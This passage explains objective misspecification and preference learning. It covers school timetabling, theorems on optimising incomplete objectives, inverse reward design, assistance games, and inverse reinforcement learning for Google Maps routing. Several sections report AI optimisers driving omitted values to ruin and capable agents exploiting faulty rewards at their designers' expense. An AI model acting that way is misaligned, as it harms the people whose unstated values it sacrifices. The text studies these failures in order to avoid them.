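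The old timetable gives this explanation considerable support. Primary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and Route Fifty reports that 30 per cent of black pupils started before 8:00, compared with 10 per cent of white pupils. A heavy penalty on change would have protected that pattern, so more stability would have meant less equity, as Goodman says.

But her figures also show that the plan would have given more pupils in every major group, including white pupils, one of the popular start times between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, only 39 per cent of white pupils started then, and no other major group had a higher share. The plan would have raised the share to around 54 per cent in each group. A 9:30 start was not among the most popular times, though it may have suited some of the families that would have lost it.

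Goodman puts more weight on process. She says the consultations, which reached about 10,000 people, never made clear how the new start times would change pupils' days, and that families had no chance to try the model themselves. The schedule appeared nine months before it was due to take effect. Education Next adds that the district released its analysis of racial equity only after angry parents had begun crowding its meetings. Ito agrees that explanation would have helped, and thinks people who understood the aims would have judged the new schedule better overall.

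Families might have understood the plan and still fought it. A father who learns that his six-year-old will start school at 7:15 understands the part of the plan that affects him. Goodman acknowledges that the change may have been unacceptable to too many families, however officials explained it.

The strongest evidence that routine itself mattered is that two organisations with good reason to like the plan's effect on equity opposed it. The NAACP, a national civil-rights group, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice argued that poorer households have less flexibility and would struggle to adjust. A dispute over popular start times does not explain their opposition, and better publicity would not have given those households more flexible jobs.

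It is unclear how much of the attachment to existing start times would have lasted after a change. Saint Paul, Minnesota, approved later high-school starts in 2016 and planned a two-year transition, which it then extended. About half of families had opposed the plan's early primary starts. The district prepared to expand after-school care and promised at least one primary school with a 9:30 start in each attendance zone. Catherine Nolet, whose son's school was due to move to 7:30, did not look forward to the change, but told Education Next that her family had known about it when they chose the school. Arline Hubbard had been "so against" a later start at her teenage son's school, but once it happened, he found it easier to get up and could still look after his nephew. Her objection was partly a prediction that turned out to be wrong, though a survey taken beforehand would have recorded it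 as a preference.

### San Francisco

Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had both worked on the Boston plan, later joined Zhen Lian on a similar problem in San Francisco. California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30, and the city's schools had as many as 18 start times. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes a method that let officials explore many timetables for themselves.

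This was possible because the timetables could be computed quickly. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, reports that a timetable had taken 30 minutes to compute in Boston. A cruder estimate of bus costs cut that to tens of seconds, and the researchers aimed for timetables that were good enough rather than the best. Officials selected constraints in a spreadsheet and looked at the results. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), they could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and "the disruption to existing routines". Dantzig had also added his limits after seeing each bad menu, but San Francisco's officials could add theirs before anyone had to live with the result.

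Showing people concrete outcomes can reveal preferences they would not have thought to list. *Optimization Meets Participation* is a project on the zones that shape which San Francisco schools children attend. According to its abstract, planners usually ask the public for preferences before showing any feasible map, which limits the public's influence on the outcome. The project proposes working out these preferences in rounds instead. Users of AI assistants have a similar choice between writing instructions and picking from finished results.

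By April 2021 San Francisco had settled on three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Delarue and colleagues report that the change covered all 133 schools and saves more than $5 million a year. In a 2022 survey of about 27,000 primary-school parents and staff, a majority approved.

The comparison with Boston is encouraging but imperfect. Officials used the tool, so a family's childcare problem still counted only if an official knew about it. The law also prevented some schools from keeping their old times. San Francisco's pupils had been learning at home during the pandemic, which Delarue describes as an opportunity to start with a "clean slate". Many families had no current school run to disrupt, so the plan might have met less resistance even if the researchers had worked as they did in Boston.

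When San Francisco's school district announced the survey, it said it wanted to learn which of the three start times people preferred and how the hours affected their daily schedules (SFUSD, 2022). By then, families had lived with the new times for most of a school year. Unlike Boston's parents, they could answer from experience, but they had also had time to get used to hours they might have refused if asked beforehand.

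## What optimisation does to whatever the goal leaves out

Variety disappeared from Stigler's diet although nobody had asked for a monotonous one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a general explanation. It models a machine that works for one person in a world of limited resources. The person cares about many attributes of that world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such an objective eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, however the machine pursues it.

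### Martin's lawn

Suppose Martin has a garden of 300 square metres. He grows vegetables on a square metres of it and fruit on b, and keeps c as lawn. The lawn produces nothing, and he uses it only for sitting out with the newspaper on summer evenings. Suppose the garden's value to him is

√a + √b + √c, where a + b + c = 300.

Martin asks a planning program to make the garden as productive as possible, and the program's objective becomes √a + √b. The square roots represent diminishing returns, meaning that the first few square metres of anything matter more than the last few.

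| Vegetables, fruit, lawn (m²) | Objective | Value to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 200 (at the start) | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Martin had more lawn than he had use for, so digging up half of it raises the garden's value for him to 30.0, its maximum. But the objective keeps rising as more lawn is removed, so the program keeps digging, and anyone watching only the objective would see steady improvement. When about 22 square metres of lawn are left, the garden's value has fallen back to where it started. Digging up those last 22 raises the objective by less than 1 and lowers the garden's value by nearly 4.

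### The theorem and its conditions

In the general model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. True value rises with every attribute. The objective depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those. A cost function, which also rises with every attribute, limits which states are feasible, and each attribute has a floor. In Martin's garden, the cost function counts only land, and every floor is zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make only two assumptions about the machine's route, that it stays within the feasible states and that the objective approaches its highest feasible value.

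So if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its lowest possible level. If a square metre of lawn were left, the machine could dig it up without lowering the objective and then raise the objective by planting beans there, so it wouldn't have finished.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster. The main theorem, which concerns how bad things can get, needs a further condition. For every level of value u, the set of states that are worth at least u and that the cost function allows, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here that means the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function rules out or that is worth less than u. According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for any u, optimising an incomplete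 objective always pushes true value down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof extends the argument about the last square metre. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u scores highest on the objective. If the omitted attribute can still fall in that state, the machine can lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something the objective counts, and score higher. The top scores therefore all belong to states worth less than u, and a machine whose score keeps approaching the maximum must end up in one of those states. Diminishing returns make the compactness condition more likely to hold, because they eventually make every trade a bad one.

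A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) wrote, roughly, that under the theorem an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad region exists. This summary makes the theorem less surprising. The theorem also doesn't cover Martin's garden, because a lawn's size cannot fall below zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the floors that would make optimisation disastrous may not exist, and that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a worst case.

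He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Martin's garden meets it, because the garden is worth 28.3 now and could be worth at most 24.5 without a lawn. If Martin had started with 280 square metres of lawn and 10 each of vegetables and fruit, the garden would have been worth 23.1, and losing the whole lawn would still have left him better off.

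Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because there is usually some reason for the way things are. That seems right for a man who has gardened the same plot for twenty years, but less so for one who moved in last week. These results concern the long run, as Neth also points out, so they don't show how soon the harm begins.

### When the lawn survives

The argument applies only when the goal and what it leaves out depend on the same resource. If Martin is fond of the blue paint on his shed, the program has no reason to change it, because repainting the shed frees no land. But most of what people enjoy at home competes for time, money and space.

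An attribute the objective omits can also increase along with one it counts. If Martin prefers to sit under his apple trees, planting more of them gives him more shade. The model excludes this by assuming that more of any attribute always uses up resources. Neth warns that such correlations can vanish under optimisation. Dwarf trees trained along wires might produce more apples per square metre but no shade.

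Or the optimisation may stop early. Everything the program did was good for Martin until it reached 100 square metres of each. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, an agent whose objective carries very little information about what people want can still do better than an uninformed policy, as long as limits on its capabilities keep it close to that policy.

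This protection weakens as optimisers improve. Pan et al. (2021), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capabilities of agents trained on faulty rewards. The more capable agents typically scored higher on the reward they were trained on and lower on the one their designers intended. In some cases the intended reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, which would make it hard to judge when to stop increasing capability.

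### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already made a much broader, informal argument in his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". He imagined a device that raises the probability of whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be far away from it. The building explodes, killing her and throwing her body far away. He could add that she must be alive, but then he would have to add that she must be unhurt, and so on for everything else he cares about.

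His 2009 *Value is Fragile* applies this to the whole future. Unless a goal system inherits human values in reliable detail, he claims, the future it shapes "will contain almost nothing of worth". In one of his examples, a mind that has every other human value but doesn't get bored might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. Stigler's beans are a mild case of the same omission.

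The theorem partly supports this. It shows how omitting one attribute can be ruinous, but only if the attributes share a resource, the omitted one can fall very low, and the optimiser doesn't stop. Yudkowsky assumed very powerful optimisation, so he could easily grant the last condition. Whether the other two hold depends on which attribute is omitted.

*On the fragility of values* includes two objections. The first is that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. If an objective contains everything Martin cares about, plus an irrelevant term that can never exceed 1, maximising the sum leaves him at most 1 worse off. An irrelevant addition to a goal is therefore much less dangerous than an omission. The second is that things nobody maximises can still be abundant, as carbon dioxide is. This is a fair criticism of the claim that omission always means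 loss, but carbon dioxide is a by-product of what people are trying to make, and lawns are not a by-product of growing beans.

The same discussion points out that many values are only means to other things. If Martin wants the lawn only as somewhere to sit, a program with this information could give him a bench instead. But he may never have thought about whether he wants the lawn for anything else.

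Yudkowsky's related thesis concerns how much information a good goal needs. As Yudkowsky puts it in *Complexity of value*, an AI that has to act well "without further looking at humans" would need a large amount of data in its preferences. The qualification matters, because most of the remedies let the machine look again. (Whether language models' evident knowledge of human values answers him is a separate dispute.)

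### Goals that leave nothing out

Adding the lawn to the objective can make the result worse. Suppose the program awards 3 points for each square metre of vegetables, 2 for fruit and 1 for lawn. The objective now includes everything Martin cares about, but the program plants all 300 square metres with vegetables because they always score the most per square metre. The garden is then worth 17.3 to him, less than when the objective left out the lawn.

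Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that this danger is general. Provided the attributes have limits, for any feasible state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, there is an objective that rises with every attribute and is highest at that state. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant with an objective that rises with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Some objectives of this kind lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether.

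They claim only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Milder errors do much less damage. If the program counts the lawn at half its true weight, maximising √a + √b + ½√c, it keeps about 33 square metres of grass, and the garden is worth 28.9, a little more than at the start. For ordinary household goals, a rough weight on the right thing may be good enough if the objective includes diminishing returns.

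Marklund and his co-authors are more pessimistic about very capable agents. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, however the agent brought them about. The information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain, measured in bits, is at least

D ÷ p,

where p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer has to divide by p because most outcomes on any list of safe ones will turn out to be unattainable, so the list must be long. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

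The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Martin's preferences don't fit this assumption, since anyone who knows he likes 100 square metres of lawn can guess how he feels about 99. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but the researchers argue that it could still need an enormous amount of information. Even so, the result seems more useful as a warning about superhuman agents in complicated surroundings than as an estimate of how much an agent would need to know to manage a garden.

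*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a different error, in which the objective rewards a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. In its main example, an agent can reach a highly rewarding final goal, but going there commits it to spending a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective gives even a small reward to an intermediate state on the way, the best policy under that objective is to stay in the intermediate state. A budgeting program that counted money in a holiday fund as slightly good in itself might likewise never book the holiday.

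### Leaving things alone, or changing the goal

A human gardener with Martin's instructions would probably leave the lawn alone or ask about it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares faulty objectives to contracts, where people also struggle to write terms that will guide someone else's behaviour as they intend. The remedies are different attempts to give an AI the understanding that the gardener would have had.

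The simplest rule is to keep every omitted attribute as it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective values the named attributes correctly. In Martin's garden this rule protects all 200 square metres of lawn, but it achieves nothing, because the remaining 100 are already divided in the best way. If he had started with 20 square metres of vegetables and 80 of fruit, evening them out would raise the garden's value slightly, from 27.6 to 28.3.

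It is also hard to follow, because the program must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but a general penalty also discourages changes people want, such as removing weeds from a lawn.

Alternatively, Martin could keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it, divided by the resources it uses. At the start, another square metre of vegetables or fruit is worth about 0.07 to Martin and another square metre of lawn about 0.035, so an objective that counts only vegetables and fruit is right for now. When all three cover 100 square metres each, another square metre of any of them is worth 0.05, and he should stop the program because he has the best possible garden.

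The guarantee holds only if the program changes things slowly compared with how often Martin checks, and never gives up lawn without using the land for something the objective counts. If it might dig up the whole lawn for one extra bean, the only safe option is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies works better in theory. The program freezes everything except the most and least sensitive attributes, improves the balance between those, and then chooses a new pair. If it starts with vegetables and lawn, the garden's value rises from 28.3 to 29.4. Balancing fruit and lawn then raises it to 29.9, and further rounds bring it closer to 30. But this version works only if someone has already thought of the lawn, because the lawn has to be named.

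Neth objects that anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a simplified objective. He suggests the looser rule of watching whether life is getting better or worse overall and stopping when it gets worse. Martin could do this from his deckchair, and San Francisco's officials did something similar when they tried out timetables on a screen. But harm can take months to notice. If the program digs in January, Martin may not miss the lawn until June. He might also blame the program for evenings spoiled by a wet summer.

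### Treating the goal as evidence

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and three colleagues proposed a method called inverse reward design. It treats a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. The machine considers many possible true reward functions and gives more weight to those under which the stated objective would have produced good behaviour in those situations.

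In the best-known experiment from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward function for a robot that must cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer's maps contain no lava, so the reward function doesn't penalise it. The robot is then put on a map with lava. If it takes the reward function literally, it may walk straight across the lava. With inverse reward design, it works out that the designer would have written the same function whether lava was harmless or disastrous, because the designer never had to consider it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and, because it plans cautiously, goes round it.

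This would help Martin if he had been thinking only of his existing beds when he gave the instruction. His words would then be no evidence of what he wants for the lawn, and a cautious program would leave it alone. The garden would stay at 28.3, as it does when the program freezes the lawn.

But suppose he was looking at the whole garden. Unlike the lava, which was missing from the designer's maps, the lawn was in plain view. Since Martin didn't mention it, the program may conclude that he doesn't value it. Yet he may have taken it for granted, as Ruth may have done with her bedroom window. To avoid this mistake, the program would need a better account of why people leave things out than the assumption that they write good objectives for the situations they can see.

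### Asking Martin

The remaining proposal, from Russell, is to leave the machine uncertain about the goal itself. He sets it out in his book *Human Compatible* and studies it with colleagues through "assistance games", in which a person and a robot work together to satisfy the person's preferences. The person can teach the robot, and the robot can act in ways that draw out information. Quanta Magazine reports that self-driving cars in such research began backing up slightly at four-way stops to let human drivers know they could go first.

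The example of Harriet's hotel room showed why a robot might let someone veto a plan. In Martin's garden, uncertainty also changes the plan itself. Suppose the program thinks Martin is equally likely to value the lawn as much as the beds or not to care about it at all. If it can't ask him, its best plan keeps about 33 square metres of lawn and has an expected value of 25.98. If it asks and he answers correctly, it can choose the best garden for his actual preference, which is worth 30.00 if he values the lawn and 24.49 if he doesn't, for an average of 27.25. Asking therefore adds 1.27 to the expected value, minus whatever he loses by being interrupted.

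The result depends heavily on the probability the program initially gives to the lawn mattering. If that probability is one in a hundred, its best plan without asking leaves a patch of grass about the size of a postcard. Asking is then worth only about 0.05, so the program would not ask if it gave even a small weight to Martin's time. If the program gives the lawn no chance of mattering, it digs up all of it without asking.

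Russell himself sees two large difficulties. People's behaviour is so far from rational that it may be very hard to infer what they want from it, and their preferences change, sometimes over a lifetime and sometimes with their mood. Martin might say in March that he would rather have the beans, then regret it on the first warm evening in June.

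## Learning which roads drivers prefer

Route choice is a good test of whether a machine can learn preferences from behaviour. People drive often, a map shows which other roads they could have taken, and speed is only one of the things they care about. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes were the fastest, according to a commercial route planner. The planner may sometimes have been wrong, but drivers also have reasons for not taking the fastest route, which they rarely tell a satnav.

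Ziebart's team, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, surveyed 21 students who drove regularly in the city. The students chose from seven routes between two familiar places on a map, once for each of six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and 15 students changed their choice with the situation. Eight of the 21 liked exploring unfamiliar areas and nine disliked it. Four map services recommended a total of three different routes for the same trip.

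### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning as a mathematical problem. In this problem, a person moves between states by taking actions. For a driver, each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn onto the next one. The learner knows the map and the driver's choice at every junction, and must find rewards that would make those choices the best available.

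The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved. A list of rewards R, one for each state, explains the behaviour if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P* is a table of the chances of moving from one state to another when the person acts as observed, and Pₐ is the same table for action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they carry on as observed. The inequality means that the person could never do better by taking action a once and then returning to their usual behaviour.

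Rewards of zero everywhere always pass this test, because if nothing matters to a driver, the route she takes is as good as any other. There may be infinitely many other solutions, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, and some of them are plausible. If the ring road is quicker and has fewer traffic lights than other routes, a driver who always takes it may want to save time or may hate traffic lights, and her choices fit either explanation.

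Ng and Russell used two rules to choose among the solutions. They preferred rewards that made the observed action better than the next best by a wide margin, and small rewards, most of them zero. These rules produce a single answer, but a driver's real reasons may be complicated, and the driver may only slightly prefer the chosen road.

The condition also requires a driver to choose perfectly every time. If she takes one road on Monday and another on Tuesday in identical conditions, she satisfies it only if she values the two exactly equally. Most people choose less consistently than that, so later methods predict how often someone will take each road.

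### Deriving the maximum-entropy method

These methods describe a route by its features, which are measurable properties such as minutes, miles of motorway and left turns. The reward for a route is a weighted sum:

R(r) = θ₁f₁(r) + θ₂f₂(r) + … + θₙfₙ(r),

where fₖ(r) is the amount of feature k on route r and θₖ is its weight. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng proposed looking for a model whose routes contain the same amount of each feature as the driver's. If she covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should do the same, on average, for the same journeys. Provided her reward really is a weighted sum of these features, the model then does as well as she does by her own standards, whatever her weights are.

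Many models can match the totals, however, and some are absurd. Ziebart and colleagues describe one in which the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), they choose the matching model with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible routes. This model makes one route more probable than another only as far as the totals require.

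Let P(r) be the probability of route r and Fₖ the average amount of feature k that drivers actually used. The task is to

maximise −Σ P(r) ln P(r)

subject to Σ P(r)fₖ(r) = Fₖ for each feature k, and Σ P(r) = 1,

where each sum runs over all the routes. The standard method, due to Lagrange, attaches a multiplier to each constraint: θₖ for feature k, and μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every P(r) is zero, so

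−ln P(r) − 1 + μ + θ₁f₁(r) + … + θₙfₙ(r) = 0.

The sum of the θ terms is the reward R(r), so ln P(r) equals the reward plus a constant. Therefore

P(r) = e^R(r) ÷ Z,

where Z is the total of e^R over all routes. A route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and an advantage of one unit makes a route about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. Economists use the same form of equation to model consumers' choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two fields.

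To find the weights, a computer starts with a guess and compares the route features those weights predict with the features of drivers' real routes. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway, and if they make fewer left turns, it lowers the weight on left turns. It repeats this until the predicted and observed amounts match. On a road map, where each turn leads to a known place, this search cannot get stuck at a second-best answer. The computer works backwards from the destination, adding up the value of all the ways to continue from each stretch of road, so it doesn't have to list every route across a city.

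Some earlier methods assigned probabilities to turns instead of whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them begin on the same road. A turn-by-turn model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, which is usually the better answer. But if the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a car park they pass, most drivers would think of them as one route, and the turn-by-turn answer would be closer.

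### What a scenic road is worth

Suppose Joan can drive home from work on the main road or along the river. The river road takes five minutes longer, and she chooses it on 70 per cent of evenings. If each minute costs her c units of reward and the scenery is worth s, the formula gives

0.7 ÷ 0.3 = e^(s − 5c), so s − 5c = ln(7 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.85.

If each minute lowers a route's value by 0.2 units, the scenery is worth 1.85 units, or about 9.2 minutes. If each minute lowers it by 0.4 units, the scenery is worth 2.85 units but only about 7.1 minutes.

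Suppose the penalty for each extra minute is fixed at 0.2. With a scenery weight of zero, the computer would predict that Joan takes the river road on 27 per cent of evenings. She takes it more often than that, so the search raises the weight. At 1 the prediction is 50 per cent, and at 1.85 it reaches 70 per cent, which matches her choices, so the search stops. If the penalty were fixed at 0.4, the search would stop at 2.85 and fit her choices equally well. Ten more years of the same commute would not show which pair of values is right, because the river road would always offer the same scenery and take the same five minutes longer.

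Joan's commute shows that the scenery is worth more than five minutes to her, but not how much more. The learner needs choices in which time and scenery vary separately. Suppose she also drives to the supermarket by one of two equally dull roads, and one takes five minutes longer. She should take the quicker road 73 per cent of the time if each extra minute lowers a road's value to her by 0.2, and 88 per cent of the time if it lowers it by 0.4. Roadworks that made the river road ten minutes slower than the main road would also help. She would still choose the river road on 46 per cent of evenings if the figure is 0.2, but on only 24 per cent if it is 0.4.

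Researchers have generalized this idea. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a learner that can design a series of tasks can identify a person's reward function if the person is fully rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that rewards learned in sufficiently different environments can transfer to new ones, even if the learner never fully identifies the rewards.

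Joan's supermarket trips help only if she values a minute equally on Saturday morning and on the way home, and she may be in more of a hurry on one trip than the other. Her 70 per cent may also come from a rule, such as taking the river road whenever it is still light. The model would then assign her a moderate liking for the river, which would be wrong for both summer and winter evenings. Adding daylight as a feature would fix that mistake, but the general problem can't be solved without some assumption about how people choose.

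### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who carried GPS recorders for 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The researchers divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent that were too short, too noisy or too circular. They described each route with 22 features: miles of each type of road, speed category and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to learn one set of weights for all the drivers, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

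On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The method got at least nine-tenths of the distance right on 53 per cent of trips, against 43 per cent for the fastest-route model. Two other inverse reinforcement learning methods scored 47 and 51 per cent on that measure. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning weights at all, and a smaller part came from using maximum entropy.

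*Navigate Like a Cabbie* describes a version with added features for accidents, congestion, closures and the time of day. It got nine-tenths of the distance right on 61 per cent of trips. The researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20, so the new features may not explain all of the improvement. In a cleaner comparison, adding traffic and time of day raised the accuracy of predicting a driver's next turn from 91.0 to 93.2 per cent.

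The researchers chose taxi drivers for their expertise. Half of them had driven a cab in Pittsburgh for nine years or more, and the researchers wanted to recommend the routes that an efficient cabbie would take. The drivers' choices are good evidence about how to get a passenger across the city, but weaker evidence about which way people like to drive home.

### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the idea to a road network with about 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, all taken from a two-week period, with users' identities removed. The baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-set penalties for things drivers dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate weights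 for individual stretches of road.

Their algorithm models a driver as comparing all the possible routes over the next few stretches of road and assuming the best route after that. Looking ahead ten steps gave the most accurate predictions and made training 70 per cent faster than the ordinary maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggest this may also be closer to how people plan.

For cars worldwide, the share of trips where the predicted route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent, but this result covers only nine cities because the team had no worldwide data for them. An exact match is a strict test, since one different turn counts as a failure. A more lenient measure, which divides the stretches of road the two routes share by all the stretches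 in either one, rose only from 0.69 to 0.72 for cars.

The results from the nine cities show where the improvement came from:

| Method | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights, linear model | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned weights, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Neural network plus a weight for every stretch of road | 50.3% | 55.6% |

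The last three rows use the new algorithm. With the largest reward model, the maximum-entropy method did almost as well, matching 50.1 per cent of car trips compared with the new algorithm's 50.3 per cent. An older method, which compares drivers' trips with a single best route instead of giving every route a probability, matched only 46.8 per cent. With a linear model, the older method did slightly worse on car trips than the hand-set penalties. Slightly more than half of the gain over the hand-set penalties came from adding a separate weight for every stretch of road. Those weights record that drivers favour or avoid a place, but not what is good or bad about it.

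Google tested the learned rewards on real users, comparing the new system with the old one. In the company's announcement, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), the engineer Matt Barnes reports "intuitive wins" in these live experiments. The paper also reports that the system was applied successfully at large scale in Google Maps. The researchers do not say whether it replaced the old system for everyone, and they give no figures on whether users were happier with their routes.

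A higher match rate is only indirect evidence that drivers are satisfied. Google recorded the trips while people were using its navigation, so some drivers were following its suggestions. Any product that learns from habits it has helped to shape has this problem. Barnes and colleagues also acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer, because the recorded routes include poor choices.

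### Why roads are an easy case

The method needs many choices to learn from, and driving provides them. People choose a route several times a day, often between the same places in different traffic. Someone who moves house twice in a lifetime gives almost no comparable evidence about where they like to live.

It also needs a record of what people turned down. A road map shows the other routes a driver could have taken, whereas a shopping receipt lists only what the customer bought. If the customer cooks lentils, the receipt doesn't show whether she would otherwise have had a takeaway or eaten nothing. But the map doesn't show which roads Joan knew about. If she has never heard of the river road, her record looks the same as if she disliked it.

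The alternatives must also have features that someone has already measured. Google's map had travel time, distance, road type, surface, speed limits and changes of street name. In 2009 Ziebart and colleagues reported preliminary experiments on how people use their time, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, but an evening at home has no equivalent of the road map. Someone would first have to define the activities, for example by deciding whether reading in the bath counts as one or two.

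### Pleasures the map does not record

Early methods gave weights only to features that researchers had picked by hand, as *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out. If a driver cares about something they left out, its influence on her choices either shows up elsewhere in the model or is lost.

A preference for something the map doesn't record may show up in the weight of a feature found on the same roads. Suppose the map records speed limits but not scenery, and that the river road has four miles with a low limit while the main road has none. If each extra minute lowers a road's score by 0.2 units, the model can match Joan's choices by adding 0.46 units for each slow mile. It will then predict that she would take another slow road, past four miles of warehouses, on 70 per cent of trips if it also added five minutes. If she is actually indifferent to slow roads,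 she would take it on 27 per cent.

Leaving the pleasure out of the model can also distort the weight it gives to time. Suppose each extra minute really lowers a route's value to Joan by 0.4 units, and she makes equal numbers of trips home and to the supermarket. She takes the slower road on 70 per cent of the trips home and 12 per cent of the supermarket trips. A model with minutes as its only feature will estimate that each minute lowers the value by only about 0.07 units, and will predict that she takes the slower road on 41 per cent of each kind of trip. It gets her total driving time exactly right but is badly wrong about both kinds of trip, and it makes her look much more patient than she is.

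The model may also miss a driver's pleasure in a road entirely. Suppose two roads are identical in every recorded feature, and Joan takes the one past her sister's house nine times in ten. The model must still predict 50 per cent for each road, because the maximum-entropy rule prevents it from adding preferences that the features do not support, and so it treats any preference with no matching feature as chance.

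Ziebart and colleagues argue that a model can learn to avoid stressful roads without any measure of stress, by learning to avoid the features that accompany it. This works well as long as the features and the stress occur together, which they don't on the warehouse road.

Giving each stretch of road its own weight partly solves this problem. In Nottingham, Google's map marked one road as private because of a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through. The new model learned a large bonus for that stretch, which offset the error. If enough people took Joan's river road for the view, the model could learn a bonus for it too, without anyone adding a feature for scenery.

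Such a bonus applies to only one place, so a satnav couldn't use it to suggest a different river road when Joan is on holiday. The bonus could also come from either a lovely view or a mistake in the map, and the satnav couldn't tell which. If developers built flats along the river, the bonus would remain until enough drivers had changed their habits.

Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, and the Pittsburgh team removed trips that were too circular. This is sensible when most such trips are GPS errors or abandoned journeys, but it can also remove drives taken for pleasure, such as a Sunday drive that ends where it began. The remaining data may therefore lack the best evidence about the people who most enjoy driving for its own sake.

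### One driver among millions

A model that pools data from many drivers can match their average behaviour without matching any individual driver. Suppose half the people on Joan's route take the river road on 90 per cent of evenings and the other half on 10 per cent. A shared model without information about who is driving will predict 50 per cent for each driver, as if everyone were indifferent. The Pittsburgh students were also split almost evenly about exploring unfamiliar areas.

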